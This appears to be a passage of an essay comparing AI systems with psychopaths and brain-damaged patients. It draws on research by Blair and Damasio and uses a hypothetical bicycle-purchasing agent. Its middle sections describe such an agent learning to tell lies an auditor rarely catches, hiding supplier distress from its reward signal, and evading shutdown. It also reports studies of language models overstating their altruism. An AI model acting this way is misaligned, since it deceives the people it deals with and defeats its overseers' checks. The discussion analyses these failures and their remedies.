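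Another difference is that a person keeps learning from punishment throughout life, while developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it. If a customer scolds the released model, it may behave better for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the next customer will get the same model. Praise doesn't change the weights either, whereas a psychopath learns from rewards and has trouble specifically with punishments.

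*Computational Dysfunction*, a 2026 preprint, attributes deficits in passive avoidance to language models in its abstract but leaves out this asymmetry. It treats biased, manipulative and deceptive outputs as disorders arising from the models' architecture. But bad behaviour alone is not evidence of a passive avoidance deficit, since a system may never have been penalised for it. To test the claim, researchers could train a model with equally large rewards and penalties and check whether it learned more slowly from the penalties. The learning rule above would not produce that result by itself, but an engineer could produce it by setting a lower learning rate for penalties.

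### Whether machines are worse off without fear

Some people think the comparison with psychopaths makes AI look better than it is. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a 2026 University of Southern California article about its researchers' work on AI, Crable wrote that human sociopaths "do at least fear repercussions for themselves". In her view, AI lacks even this restraint because it does not fear pain or death.

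One of the best-known theories about psychopaths is that they have too little fear of consequences, so it is strange to credit them with a healthy amount. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* notes that psychopathic offenders are especially likely to reoffend, which suggests that the threat of prison doesn't deter them enough. Crable could answer that the 2016 review found little evidence that they feel less afraid. But if they do feel afraid and still reoffend, giving a machine the same feeling would not make it safe.

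Her claim is mistaken about training. The fast learner stopped pressing without any fear, and a bicycle manufacturer can likewise train its purchasing agent to stop lying to suppliers. The training works if the agent lies less often after being penalized, whether or not it dreads the penalty.

The claim is stronger for deterrence. Most people have never been to prison but would hate to go there, so the law can influence them without punishing them. A machine that has finished training may get no further penalties, and a threat will affect it only if its training has given it a reason to avoid what is threatened. If someone told the purchasing agent that lying was a crime, it might obey because it had learned to follow the law. Without that training, it might treat the information as irrelevant to the purchase.

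Crable also warns that threatening to shut an AI down could encourage it to evade detection. This is consistent with her claim that AI doesn't fear death only if a machine can avoid being shut down without being afraid of it. A machine could do that if shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, as switching off the purchasing agent would prevent it from buying the saddles. But then the machine has something to lose, and its makers can use that to influence it.

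Fearing punishment is also different from caring about other people. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because he fears an inspector may cheat his customers when the inspector is away. If engineers gave a machine a fear of consequences, it too might be honest only when it was being watched.

### Penalties that teach an agent to hide

Engineers can have this problem with penalties even when the agent isn't afraid of anything, because they can only penalise what they detect. Suppose that a false claim about a rival's offer saves the bicycle manufacturer money and gives the purchasing agent a reward of +0.5. If an auditor discovers the lie, the agent also gets a penalty of −1. With a probability p of being caught, the average reward for lying is:

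0.5 − p

The agent gets a reward of 0 for telling the truth. If it invents a named competitor, the auditor can try to call that company, and he catches the lie 80% of the time. The average reward is −0.3, so the agent learns to stop. If it hints that "other suppliers have been more flexible", the auditor may catch it only 10% of the time, for an average reward of +0.4. If the agent started out telling both kinds of lie, training would make the crude one rarer and the subtle one more common. The auditor would find fewer lies and might conclude that the agent had become honest.

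The agent doesn't need to understand that anyone is checking. It tries different wordings, and training strengthens those that earn the most. A more capable agent that knows about the auditor could look for undetectable lies on purpose and would probably find them sooner.

A larger penalty deters only some lies. If the manufacturer raises it from −1 to −10, the hint earns an average of −0.5 and the truth becomes the better choice. But a lie the auditor catches only once in a hundred times would earn +0.4 again. Heavier penalties increase the advantage of lies that are very hard to detect over lies that are merely hard to detect.

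This is a problem of learning too well. The fast learner in the earlier example would give up the crude lie sooner than the slow learner, but it could also discover the subtle lie sooner. An agent that learned from punishment as poorly as a psychopath would keep telling crude lies and getting caught. Fixing this would help the manufacturer only if the penalties matched actual lying closely enough.

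The manufacturer could bring the two closer together by checking a random sample of deals with the suppliers, so that careful wording would not lower the chance of being caught. It could also penalize a mistake less when the agent reports it than when the auditor finds it. If the penalty is 0.2 for a reported mistake and 1 for a discovered one, reporting has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%.

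Another option is to penalise the agent for harming its suppliers, whether or not it lied. An agent that lost reward when a saddle-maker went bankrupt would have a reason to avoid ruining one, whatever the method. Someone would still have to measure the harm, and the agent might learn to buy only from suppliers whose accounts the auditor never saw.

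## Blair's account of how another's distress stops violence

When a small child hurts another, the victim usually makes the harm obvious. A boy who pushes his sister off a swing sees her cry, whether or not a parent is watching. James Blair based a theory of psychopathy on how people respond to such distress. In 1995 he proposed that humans have a violence inhibition mechanism, which interrupts an attack when the victim shows distress, and that this mechanism is faulty in psychopaths.

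### From fighting dogs to moral learning

Blair took the idea from ethologists, who study animal behaviour. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1961), in *The Fighting Behavior of Animals*, recounts Konrad Lorenz's description of fights between wolves and between dogs. The animals bite each other until one starts to lose and turns its head away, exposing its throat. Its rival then immediately stops attacking. A young rail, a marsh bird, can stop an adult from pecking it by presenting the back of its head, the most sensitive part of its body.

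In Blair's human version, a sad or frightened expression has the same effect as the exposed throat. Blair, Marsh and colleagues (2006), in *Neuro-Cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, set out how the mechanism could also teach a child right from wrong. Suppose the boy is called Leo and his sister is called Mia:

1. Leo pushes Mia off the swing, and she looks frightened and cries.
2. Her expression activates the mechanism. Leo's body becomes aroused, his attention goes to Mia, and the brainstem system that responds to threats usually makes him freeze.
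3. Leo finds this unpleasant and associates it with what he has just done.
4. After enough episodes, the mere thought of pushing someone activates the mechanism, so he is less likely to do it.

The reaction that ends one attack therefore discourages the next. This reaction depends only on signs of distress, not on information about violence, so Leo would react in much the same way if Mia were crying over a dead hamster.

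Blair thinks smacking Leo would teach him the same lesson less well. In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, he points out that a child associates a punishment with whatever best predicts it. If Leo's father smacks him only when he catches him, the best predictor is his father, so Leo learns to fear his father rather than to dislike hurting Mia. He may then hold back only when his father is around. Mia's distress, by contrast, is there nearly every time he hurts her, so hurting her is what best predicts it.

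If Leo lacked the mechanism, he could push Mia to get the swing and her distress would not deter him. Blair therefore expects psychopaths to be especially prone to instrumental aggression. *The roles of orbital frontal cortex in the modulation of antisocial behavior* (Blair, 2004) defines this as aggression used to reach a goal, usually to get the victim's possessions or to gain status, and gives bullying as an example. Reactive aggression, such as lashing out when frustrated, has no such goal. Several disorders make people more prone to reactive aggression, but psychopaths have high levels of both kinds.

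Blair also cites a 1997 study by Wootton and colleagues, in which parenting that encouraged empathy was associated with less antisocial behaviour in most children, but not in those with the emotional traits of psychopathy. We would expect this if such parenting works by drawing children's attention to other people's distress, which children with these traits don't find unpleasant.

The missing mechanism does not explain why anyone would want to hurt people. Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, argues that poverty, for example, is unrelated to the emotional part of psychopathy but makes antisocial behaviour more likely, because people who are short of money have a motive for it.

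### The integrated emotion systems account

In 2002, the philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that the theory did not explain how people reason about mere conventions, such as not talking in class, and that it seemed to count too many things as wrong. Under the theory, people who have seen the great distress of earthquake victims should find earthquakes aversive, but nobody thinks earthquakes are immoral.

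Blair had meanwhile been replacing the mechanism with a more general theory, the integrated emotion systems account. Its main component is the amygdala, which learns to associate actions and objects with the good or bad things that follow them. These include Mia's distress, Leo's own pain and the happiness of someone he has helped. The amygdala passes the expected outcome to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which helps Leo choose between actions. When he thinks of pushing Mia again, the expectation that she will cry counts against it.

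On this account, psychopaths have trouble associating anything with a bad outcome. This single fault could explain both their callousness and their mistakes in Lykken's maze. It could also explain why they recognise emotional words as words no faster than neutral ones, when most people recognise the emotional words faster. Blair thinks a word like "murder" has acquired an unpleasant association for most people, and that activity in the amygdala makes it stand out.

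The newer theory explains more than the old one but has to fit more evidence. Newman's experiments are a problem for it, because the prisoners' fear responses were normal when they paid attention to the threat. Blair points out that psychopaths can do some things that seem to involve the amygdala, such as judging someone's state of mind from their eyes, so he does not compare psychopathy to the complete loss of a brain region.

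Blair and colleagues added theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, to explain why earthquakes are bad but not wrong. On their account, a harmful event is wrong only if someone intended the harm. They count side effects as intended if the person could have expected them. For example, a drunk driver who kills five people did not set out to kill them, but he chose to get drunk and could have expected that this might lead to harm.

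Blair and colleagues use the same idea to explain an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Participants read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, which he says he doesn't care about. 85% said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Blair and colleagues suggest that the harm stands out because it is unpleasant to think about, whereas the benefit doesn't stand out from the profit. They predicted that psychopaths would be less inclined to say the chairman intended the harm.

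### Distress pictures and frightened faces

Blair and three colleagues tested the original theory in 1997 by measuring skin conductance, as Lykken had done, while people looked at pictures of others in distress. The psychopaths' responses were weaker. A 1979 study by Aniskiewicz had also found reduced bodily responses to other people's distress.

These results only partly fit step 2 of the theory. Nobody in the 1997 experiment was attacking anyone, so it could not show whether distress interrupts an attack. A person might sweat when a victim cries and still continue the attack.

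Blair and other researchers have tested whether psychopaths can recognise distress from a face. Blair reports that they are worse than other people at recognising sadness and fear, particularly in childhood, but usually recognise disgust normally. He attributes the difference to disgust depending on other parts of the brain. However, results on how well adult psychopaths recognise emotions are inconsistent, as the prison experiments on empathy showed.

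Failing to recognise distress would also be a different fault from being indifferent to it. A man who doesn't notice that his victim is terrified lacks information that someone could give him. A successful con man already has that information, so Blair's theory explains him only if the fault lies in what happens after he recognises the distress.

### Talking in class and hitting a classmate

The best-known test of the theory concerns moral judgement. Psychologists distinguish moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, from conventional ones, such as talking in class. Children can tell them apart from about 39 months. They usually think hitting is more serious and explain that it hurts the victim, whereas they say talking in class is against the rules. The difference is clearest when a researcher asks whether the act would be acceptable if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher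 allowed it. Children usually answer that talking would then be acceptable but hitting would still be wrong.

Children distinguish moral from conventional transgressions by whether there is a victim, even when they don't know what the act is. In a study by the psychologist Judith Smetana, children heard about acts with made-up names. If they heard that "X has done dool" and made Y cry, they treated dool as a moral transgression, but if the teacher told X off instead, they treated it as a conventional one.

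Blair's theory explains this. Talking in class is wrong because it makes the teacher angry, so it stops being wrong if she allows it. But Mia would still cry if the teacher allowed Leo to hit her, so he would still find the thought of hitting her unpleasant. A child doesn't need much understanding of other minds to react this way. Children with autism often have trouble with theory of mind, yet Blair found in 1996 that they could distinguish the two kinds of transgression.

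On Blair's account, a psychopath should have no special reaction to hitting. If he thinks hitting is wrong only because a rule forbids it, he should say it would be fine without the rule. Blair compared psychopaths with other offenders and found that the psychopaths did have trouble telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but they made the opposite mistake of saying that breaking a convention would be wrong even without the rule.

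| Would it be acceptable if the person in charge allowed it? | Talking in class | Hitting a classmate |
|---|---|---|
| Most children and adults | Yes | No |
| Expected from someone unmoved by distress | Yes | Yes |
| The usual answers of Blair's adult psychopaths | No | No |

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, correctly reports that the psychopaths tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it. Nerantzi reverses this result when she writes that, for psychopaths, all transgressions are conventional. Her version is easy to believe because the theory would lead us to expect it.

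One explanation is that offenders want to impress their assessors. A man who hopes to be released has good reason to call everything wrong, including talking in class. A defender of Blair could add that a man who saw the difference would have known which rules he could safely relax. According to an article from IEET, a technology think tank, the psychopaths were also less likely to focus on the harm done, which fits the theory better. But the experiments were small, with 20 and 40 adults in two of them and 32 young people in another.

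Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried again with 109 prisoners, using a forced-choice version of the task to make it harder for prisoners to create a good impression. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. Some facets of psychopathy did, as did IQ and other factors unrelated to psychopathy. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

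I find this result more convincing than Blair's original one because the sample was larger and the task accounted for strategic answers. It counts against the claim that psychopaths in general cannot see any difference between hurting people and breaking a rule of etiquette, though it doesn't rule out a smaller problem linked to particular traits.

Knowing that harm is wrong is also different from caring about it. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) gave 222 male offenders a questionnaire on five areas of morality. Men with higher psychopathy scores showed less support for preventing harm and for fairness, but no less for authority, loyalty or purity. This seems to be what we would expect if other people's distress affected them less, although the men were only reporting their own values.

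Some researchers think psychopathic people misjudge what society considers wrong, while others think psychopathic people understand society's standards but don't share them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study in which American workers reported either what they themselves found acceptable or what they thought society would. The study's results suggest that both explanations are partly right.

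### Whether the signal has to be felt

If psychopaths mostly know what is wrong, Blair's ideas about moral judgement need changing, but his original idea about violence could still be right. That idea requires a signal that occurs when someone else is in distress, interrupts what the agent is doing, and makes similar actions less likely in future. This is the kind of aversive signal engineers use in reinforcement learning, except that it depends on what happens to another person.

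That description does not require the agent to feel the signal. Blair explains part of his theory with a simple computer model made of two groups of units, one standing for the amygdala and the other for the parts of the brain that process sights and sounds. Whenever a unit in one group is active at the same time as a unit in the other, the connection between them strengthens. Suppose one unit represents the thought of pushing Mia and another represents the reaction to her crying. After enough pushes, activity in the first will set off the second, though hardly anyone would say that the units were upset.

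Blair suggests that in psychopaths, too little of the unpleasant signal may reach the amygdala, its neurons may respond too weakly to the signal, or their connections may fail to strengthen. A programmer could reproduce or correct any of these faults in the model without deciding whether the model had experiences.

People often find it unpleasant to see someone in distress, and that feeling might be essential to how the human mechanism works. We can't tell from the experiments, which measured sweating, the recognition of faces and answers to questions. Even if the feeling is essential in humans, it might not be in a machine, just as feathers are essential to a pigeon's flight but not to an aeroplane's.

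### Giving the purchasing agent a distress signal

The bicycle manufacturer could build something similar into its purchasing agent. Suppose a program scores each supplier's messages for distress from 0 to 10. The manufacturer could add a stop rule, so that at 7 or above the agent breaks off the negotiation and refers it to a manager. Or it could subtract the score from the agent's reward during training, which would teach the agent to avoid offers that upset people.

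| | Human mechanism, according to Blair | Stop rule | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A sad or frightened expression | A message that scores 7 or more | Any score above 0 during training |
| Immediate effect | The person freezes and attends to the victim | The agent stops and calls a manager | None |
| Effect on later choices | Thinking of the act becomes unpleasant | None | The agent makes such offers less often |

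To copy what Blair describes, the manufacturer would need both the stop rule and the penalty. The stop rule would protect a saddle-maker already in trouble, and the penalty would make the agent less likely to get him into trouble. Neither would require the agent to feel sorry for him.

**Hidden distress.** The trouble is that the score measures signs of distress, and the agent can influence those. Suppose harsh terms save the manufacturer money worth 5 points of reward but lead to a message that scores 8 for distress:

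5 − 8 = −3

Fair terms would earn 0, so the agent learns to offer those. But now suppose it tries making suppliers reply on a form with a few fixed answers and a small box for comments. The saddle-maker is just as worried, but his reply scores only 2:

5 − 2 = +3

Harsh terms with a form are now the best option. The agent could get a similar result by promising the saddle-maker a large order it never intended to place. Like the lies in the auditor's example, these tricks could emerge from training without any plan to deceive. People also protect themselves from distress, for example when they dismiss an employee by email. Phoning a random sample of suppliers would help here too.

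Suppliers will also learn what makes the agent stop, and some may fake distress. If 5 out of 100 are close to bankruptcy and another 20 pretend to be, a program that believes them all will send the manager 25 referrals, 20 of them false, and the manager will probably stop reading them carefully. Raising the threshold from 7 to 9 could make matters worse, because a good actor may still pass it while a proud saddle-maker who writes only that "things are a little tight" does not. Asking to see suppliers' accounts before offering help would be slower but would make distress harder to fake.

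Suppose a leather supplier meets the agent's low price by dumping chemicals in a river. The people downstream don't write to the agent, so the distress score stays at 0. Human morality has a similar weakness. According to Blair and colleagues, people treat an act as merely conventional if they believe it has no victim. Smetana found, for example, that whether people treated abortion as a moral matter depended on whether they thought it involved a victim. To avoid poisoning the river, the agent would have to predict harm to people who never contact it, and give that harm some weight.

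A distress signal can also stop an agent when it should carry on. A nurse who froze whenever a child cried could not vaccinate a child who cried. Blair and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a parent punishes a child for the child's own good, and suggest that we weigh the child's present distress against her future welfare. The purchasing agent would also need to weigh distress, since even a fair rejection may upset a supplier. But it might then decide that cheap saddles are worth a supplier's bankruptcy. The manufacturer would have to specify which benefits count and how much, or leave those cases to the manager.

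### Whether an unfelt signal would be care

Some people would say an agent with a distress signal still doesn't care about anyone. Nerantzi argues that you can't understand what it means to harm someone unless you know from experience what pain is. On her view, the purchasing agent could stop at exactly the right moments and still not understand why anyone wanted it to stop.

She may well be right about care, but the saddle-maker's more urgent question is whether he will go bankrupt. A lift door that reopens when it touches your arm avoids crushing it without caring about it. The manufacturer can test how well its agent protects suppliers by counting how many it ruins, and the result doesn't depend on how we define care.

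The two questions would be connected if feeling helped an agent notice harms its designers had not thought of. Someone who cared about you would ask whether the lift had hurt your arm, and might notice that your coat was still caught in the door. Perhaps a machine that knew what pain was like would be better at noticing such harms, which is one reason to consider robots that can be harmed. But psychopaths know what pain is like. Leo could have fallen off the swing a dozen times and still not mind pushing Mia. A machine that felt pain would also need something that made other people's pain count when it decided what to do.

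## Patients who know the rules but no longer follow them

Some adults who have always behaved responsibly stop doing so after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Blair thinks helps Leo choose between actions. They lose jobs, savings and marriages, yet they can still explain what a sensible or decent person would do. In the 1970s Blumer and Benson called this change "pseudopsychopathy". Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio later called it "acquired sociopathy", which is now the better-known name.

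These patients are relevant to the comparison between AI and psychopaths because they appear to have lost feeling but kept their intelligence. If a lack of feeling were enough to make an intelligent agent ruthless, these patients would have become ruthless.

### E.V.R.

Eslinger and Damasio described their most famous patient, E.V.R., in 1985. He had been prudent and dependable until, at 35, surgery for a brain tumour left him with ventromedial prefrontal damage on both sides. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced, and had a short relationship with a disreputable partner.

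Damasio, in *Descartes' Error* (1994), describes a patient he calls Elliot, who is almost certainly the same man. Surgeons removed the same kind of tumour from the same part of the brain, and the bankruptcy and divorces match. For Elliot's test results, the book also cites a 1991 paper by Jeffrey Saver and Damasio about "a patient with acquired sociopathy". The accounts differ on whether he ended up living with his parents or a sibling.

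At the office, Elliot had no trouble reading and understanding a client's documents. But if his job was to sort them, he might spend the whole day reading one, or a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort by date or size. His employer fired him after repeated warnings. He then put all his savings into a scheme with a partner his friends had warned him about, and lost everything.

Psychologists could find nothing wrong with Elliot. His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory and attention were normal. He also did well on tests that usually reveal frontal damage, such as sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing. Saver therefore tested whether Elliot had forgotten how people are supposed to treat each other.

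| What Saver tested | Example | Elliot's result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of ways out of a social predicament | You have broken your spouse's flowerpot and want to prevent a row | As good as the comparison group |
| Considering consequences without a prompt | A bank teller hands you too much money | Better than the comparison group |
| Finding means to a social goal | Someone moves to a new area and ends up with good friends; how did it happen? | No impairment |
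| Predicting what people will do | Choose the cartoon panel that comes next | Normal |
| Moral reasoning | Should a man steal a drug to save his wife's life? | Between stages 4 and 5 on a five-stage scale |

The last result was good, since most middle-class American men of about Elliot's age reason at stage 3 or 4. Eslinger had also asked Elliot whether he would steal if he needed money and was almost certain not to be caught. Elliot answered much as the laboratory staff would have.

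In most of these tasks, Elliot had to list or describe options, not pick one, and nobody responded to his answers as people do in real life. In one session he listed many sensible options, then said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio concluded that Elliot's reasoning failed late, at or near the point of choosing.

Patients with this kind of damage may also lack some social knowledge that verbal tests miss. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 20 patients with ventromedial damage were worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine patients with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes were not. Someone who knows that it is rude to bore a guest may still do it if he can't tell that the guest is bored.

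### Somatic markers

Damasio at first concentrated on Elliot's intelligence and overlooked his emotions. Elliot described the collapse of his life so calmly that Damasio felt he was suffering more from the story than Elliot was. Elliot said he no longer had any reaction, good or bad, to subjects that used to move him.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose that, before his illness, Elliot had thought of going into business with a man who had cheated his last two partners. On Damasio's account, the decision would have gone roughly like this:

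1. Elliot imagines the partnership going wrong.
2. His ventromedial prefrontal cortex has linked situations like this with the bad experiences that followed them, and it sets off part of the same bodily reaction again. His stomach might tighten, for example. The brain can also simulate the reaction without involving the body.
3. The reaction marks the option as bad and keeps his attention on the danger.
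4. He drops the idea, or at least thinks harder before he signs.

After the damage, Elliot can still imagine the partnership failing, but the thought sets off no reaction, so it has little weight against the money he hopes to make next month. Damasio calls this "myopia for the future".

Damasio distinguishes an emotion, which is a set of changes in the body and brain, from a feeling, which is the perception of those changes. He thinks a somatic marker can influence a choice without the person noticing it. So even for humans, his hypothesis doesn't require a conscious feeling at the moment of decision.

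With Daniel Tranel, Damasio looked for the missing reaction by measuring skin conductance, as Lykken had done with psychopaths. People watched hundreds of slides, most of them bland but a few showing disturbing scenes. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes responded strongly to the disturbing slides, but the patients with frontal damage had no skin response to them.

Their skin did respond to a sudden hand clap or a deep breath, so the nerves and sweat glands were working. They could also describe the slides afterwards and explain why a picture was sad or horrifying, so they had paid attention. One patient volunteered that he knew the pictures ought to disturb him, but that they did not.

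### Two good decks and two bad ones

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara designed a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task, to imitate decisions in ordinary life. The player receives a $2,000 loan in play money and turns over cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player does not know that the game will end after 100 cards, and may not take notes.

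| Deck | Each card pays | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Several, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | Several, adding up to $250 | +$250 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 | +$25 |

At these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while one who took them all from C and D would win $2,500.

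Healthy players usually try all four decks, prefer A and B for a while, and switch to C and D within about 30 cards. The patients kept choosing A and B and had to borrow more money. Elliot wanted to win, and by the end he could say which decks were bad. He played just as badly when he tried again a few months later.

Skin conductance rose after a win or a loss in both the patients and the healthy players. The healthy players also began to respond before taking a card from a bad deck, and this response grew as the game went on, but the patients never developed it. Damasio takes this as evidence that their brains did not learn to predict the bad outcome, or at least did not make the prediction available when they chose.

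The game is easy for a program that has no feelings. Suppose it takes ten cards from each deck and calculates the averages. Its gains and losses on these 40 cards cancel out. It now has the figures in the last column of the table, so it takes the other 60 cards from C and D and finishes $1,500 ahead. Unlike the program, people can't keep an exact tally of four decks in their heads, so they need something like a hunch.

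A slightly different program, one that remembers what each deck pays but forgets every penalty after ten turns, would play like Elliot. After losing $1,250 on deck B, it would avoid that deck for ten turns and then go back for the $100 cards. The patients also avoided a deck immediately after losing money on it, as healthy players did, but soon returned to it. The two programs have equally little feeling, and they play differently only because their memories differ.

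People make most decisions without knowing the average result of each option. Nobody can try a business partner ten times and then choose again. A machine that had to decide whom to trust would need to estimate how well each option was likely to turn out and use that estimate to choose. The estimate would do the job of a somatic marker, but it could be a learned number like V in reinforcement learning.

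### Doubts about the gambling task

Damasio suspected that bodily signals guide players before they consciously know which decks are bad. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that they knew which decks were better at least as reliably as they chose them. A player who knows that deck B loses money has less need for a bodily signal to avoid it. But this does not explain why Elliot, who also knew, took the cards anyway.

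The order of the cards is another problem. Decks A and B pay well before the first heavy losses, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. Schneider and Koenigs cite research in which ventromedial patients had trouble adjusting when a choice stopped being rewarded. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with this damage played about as well as healthy people. This suggests that some of them have trouble revising a first impression, which is a narrower problem than being unable to anticipate bad outcomes.

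Damage to other parts of the frontal lobes can also make people play badly. Schneider and Koenigs still think the ventromedial region has a special role, partly because a study of 344 patients with brain damage linked poor play most strongly to damage in that region. They attribute poor play after damage elsewhere to general problems with planning and control.

These patients may not feel much less than other people. In a 1996 study they reported sharp falls in negative emotion, but in a 2011 study they responded normally when researchers tried to change their mood, and generally had more negative feelings than usual. Results on regret conflict too, perhaps because the damage in one study extended further to the side. Bechara and Damasio suggest that the patients respond normally to losing money and abnormally only to the prospect of losing it. If so, "loss of feeling" is too broad a description.

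Other experiments suggest that patients have trouble comparing the value of their options. Some patients choose inconsistently, preferring X to Y and Y to Z but not X to Z. In one study, patients kept choosing a food they had already eaten their fill of. An agent with this fault would be bad at pursuing any goal, selfish or not.

### Ruining oneself and preying on others

The patients resemble psychopaths in several ways. They can state moral rules but still break them, many show little emotion, and they sweat less than other people before a punishment, as Lykken's psychopaths did.

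But Elliot was not a predator. His failures harmed his family badly, but there is no sign that he set out to exploit them, and his business deals hurt him most. Greene and Haidt (2002) write that patients like E.V.R. are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. Some patients with this kind of damage are irritable and behave badly around others. In the 1930s, a surgeon removed much of a New York stockbroker's frontal lobes. Afterwards the man made cruel remarks about his wife and flew into verbal rages when frustrated, but he was never physically violent. He kept planning to return to work but never took the first step.

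A weak reaction to future trouble is therefore not enough to make someone predatory. A con man must also want other people's money and stick to a plan long enough to get it. Elliot could have described a good fraud, but he probably would have spent hours on a minor decision, such as how to file letters, instead of carrying it out.

Elliot looks rather like some of Cleckley's self-destructive patients, but much less like the cold strategist in Nerantzi's version of the analogy. Nerantzi mentions Elliot to show that people need emotions to make decisions. She can still call psychopaths rational because she claims only that they lack moral emotions, while Elliot lost a much wider range.

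This defence doesn't work for machines, because on her view they have no emotions at all. An unfeeling machine should dither and lose money if it resembles Elliot, but coolly pursue its advantage if it resembles a subclinical psychopath. The machine lacks feeling in both cases, so that lack can't determine which prediction is right.

Elliot's case supports the view that a person can lose the ability to act on what he knows, and that lost emotion may be part of the reason. The usual result is bad judgement about money, work and relationships, which doesn't support the fear that a machine without feelings would be ruthless.

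### Damage in infancy

Elliot had decades to learn how to behave before his tumour. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, reported on two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. The woman stole, lied and lost every job because she was unreliable and broke the rules. She blamed other people for her troubles, never expressed guilt, and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The man had lost part of his right frontal lobe to a tumour at three months old, and he also behaved in seriously antisocial ways.

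Unlike Elliot, both did badly on tests of social and moral reasoning. They treated moral dilemmas mainly as questions of how to avoid punishment, as young children do. Greene and Haidt contrast them with patients like E.V.R., whose damage came later and who mostly harm themselves.

| | Damage in adulthood | Damage in infancy | Psychopathy without known brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | Mostly intact | Impaired | Mostly intact |
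| Guilt and empathy | Often reduced | Little or none in the 1999 cases | Reduced |
| Who suffers most | Usually the patient and his family | The patient and other people | Other people, and often the psychopath too |
| Ability to pursue a long-term goal | Poor | Poor | Varies widely |

One explanation is that children need emotional reactions to learn right from wrong, while adults can keep the knowledge after they lose the reactions. This fits Blair's account of how Leo learns not to push Mia. A child who felt nothing when his sister cried would miss many such lessons.

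Two patients are a small sample, though, and early damage may disrupt other abilities that moral learning depends on. A man described in 1948, whose frontal lobes were damaged around the time of birth, turned out somewhat differently. He stole and could not keep a job, and neither reward nor punishment seemed to influence him. Yet he was generally docile, and his doctors compared his manners to those of an English valet.

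Language models don't fit this developmental explanation. They didn't grow up among crying siblings, yet they can explain in detail why it is wrong to push a child off a swing. Their knowledge comes from a vast amount of human writing and later training. The two patients also grew up among people who talked about right and wrong, but that did not give them normal moral knowledge. Apparently, a language model either can learn moral rules without whatever these patients lacked or has some substitute for it.

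Even damage in adulthood can affect moral judgement. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage. In some, the only way to save several lives is to do something horrible, such as smothering a crying baby whose noise would lead soldiers to a group in hiding. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of such acts, but they still rejected harmful acts that nearly everyone considers wrong.

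The patients approved harm that saved more lives, so their answers were not selfish, though someone could call them cold. The answers suggest that horror at an act normally has a strong influence on such judgments, and has less after the damage. If a machine gave the same answers, we would have reason to ask how it weighed the harm to one person against the benefit to several, but the answers alone would not make it a psychopath.

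### Language models that state a norm and break it

Language models also sometimes state a norm and then break it. The purchasing agent from the bicycle factory might explain that inventing a rival's offer is wrong, then invent one in the next negotiation. This looks like Elliot's problem, and several groups have tried to measure how often models do this.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but scored 65.6% when they had to act. The gap of 12 percentage points was slightly larger than the typical variation between models, and three-quarters of the models overstated their altruism. The models scored highest on a third measure, which tested how readily they associated altruism with good things. Differences between companies were not statistically significant.

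*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten leading models from American and Chinese companies and a group of human participants. Each filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, then chose what to do in everyday scenarios that tested the same values. In both models and humans, the answers matched the choices only modestly.

Thinking first doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used 4,941 scenarios to compare the values that models stated with the dialogue they then wrote. The two often failed to match, even when the models reasoned explicitly about their values beforehand. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation" because the reasoning looks principled but does not produce matching behaviour.

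Elliot, too, could reason well about a social problem without acting well. But his reasoning often left him unable to choose, whereas a language model can write three paragraphs in favour of honesty and then readily produce a line of dialogue that is a lie.

### Whether missing feeling explains the gap

The human results are a reason to doubt that missing feelings explain the gap between machines' stated values and their choices. The people in *Knowing But Not Doing* presumably had ordinary emotions, yet their choices matched their stated values only modestly. Missing feelings could still widen the gap in machines, but the gap alone is not evidence that they do.

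If none of the models has feelings, the lack of feelings also can't explain why three-quarters of them overstated their altruism and the rest did not. They must differ in something else, such as their training, their abilities or how they interpreted the questions.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* offers three possible explanations. Training may reward models for expressing kind values but not for acting on them. Models may tend to agree with flattering descriptions of themselves. Or a model may represent altruism as good but act in its own interest by default. The third explanation sounds most like acquired sociopathy, but it mainly restates the result. It also differs from Elliot's case, since his choices were bad for him.

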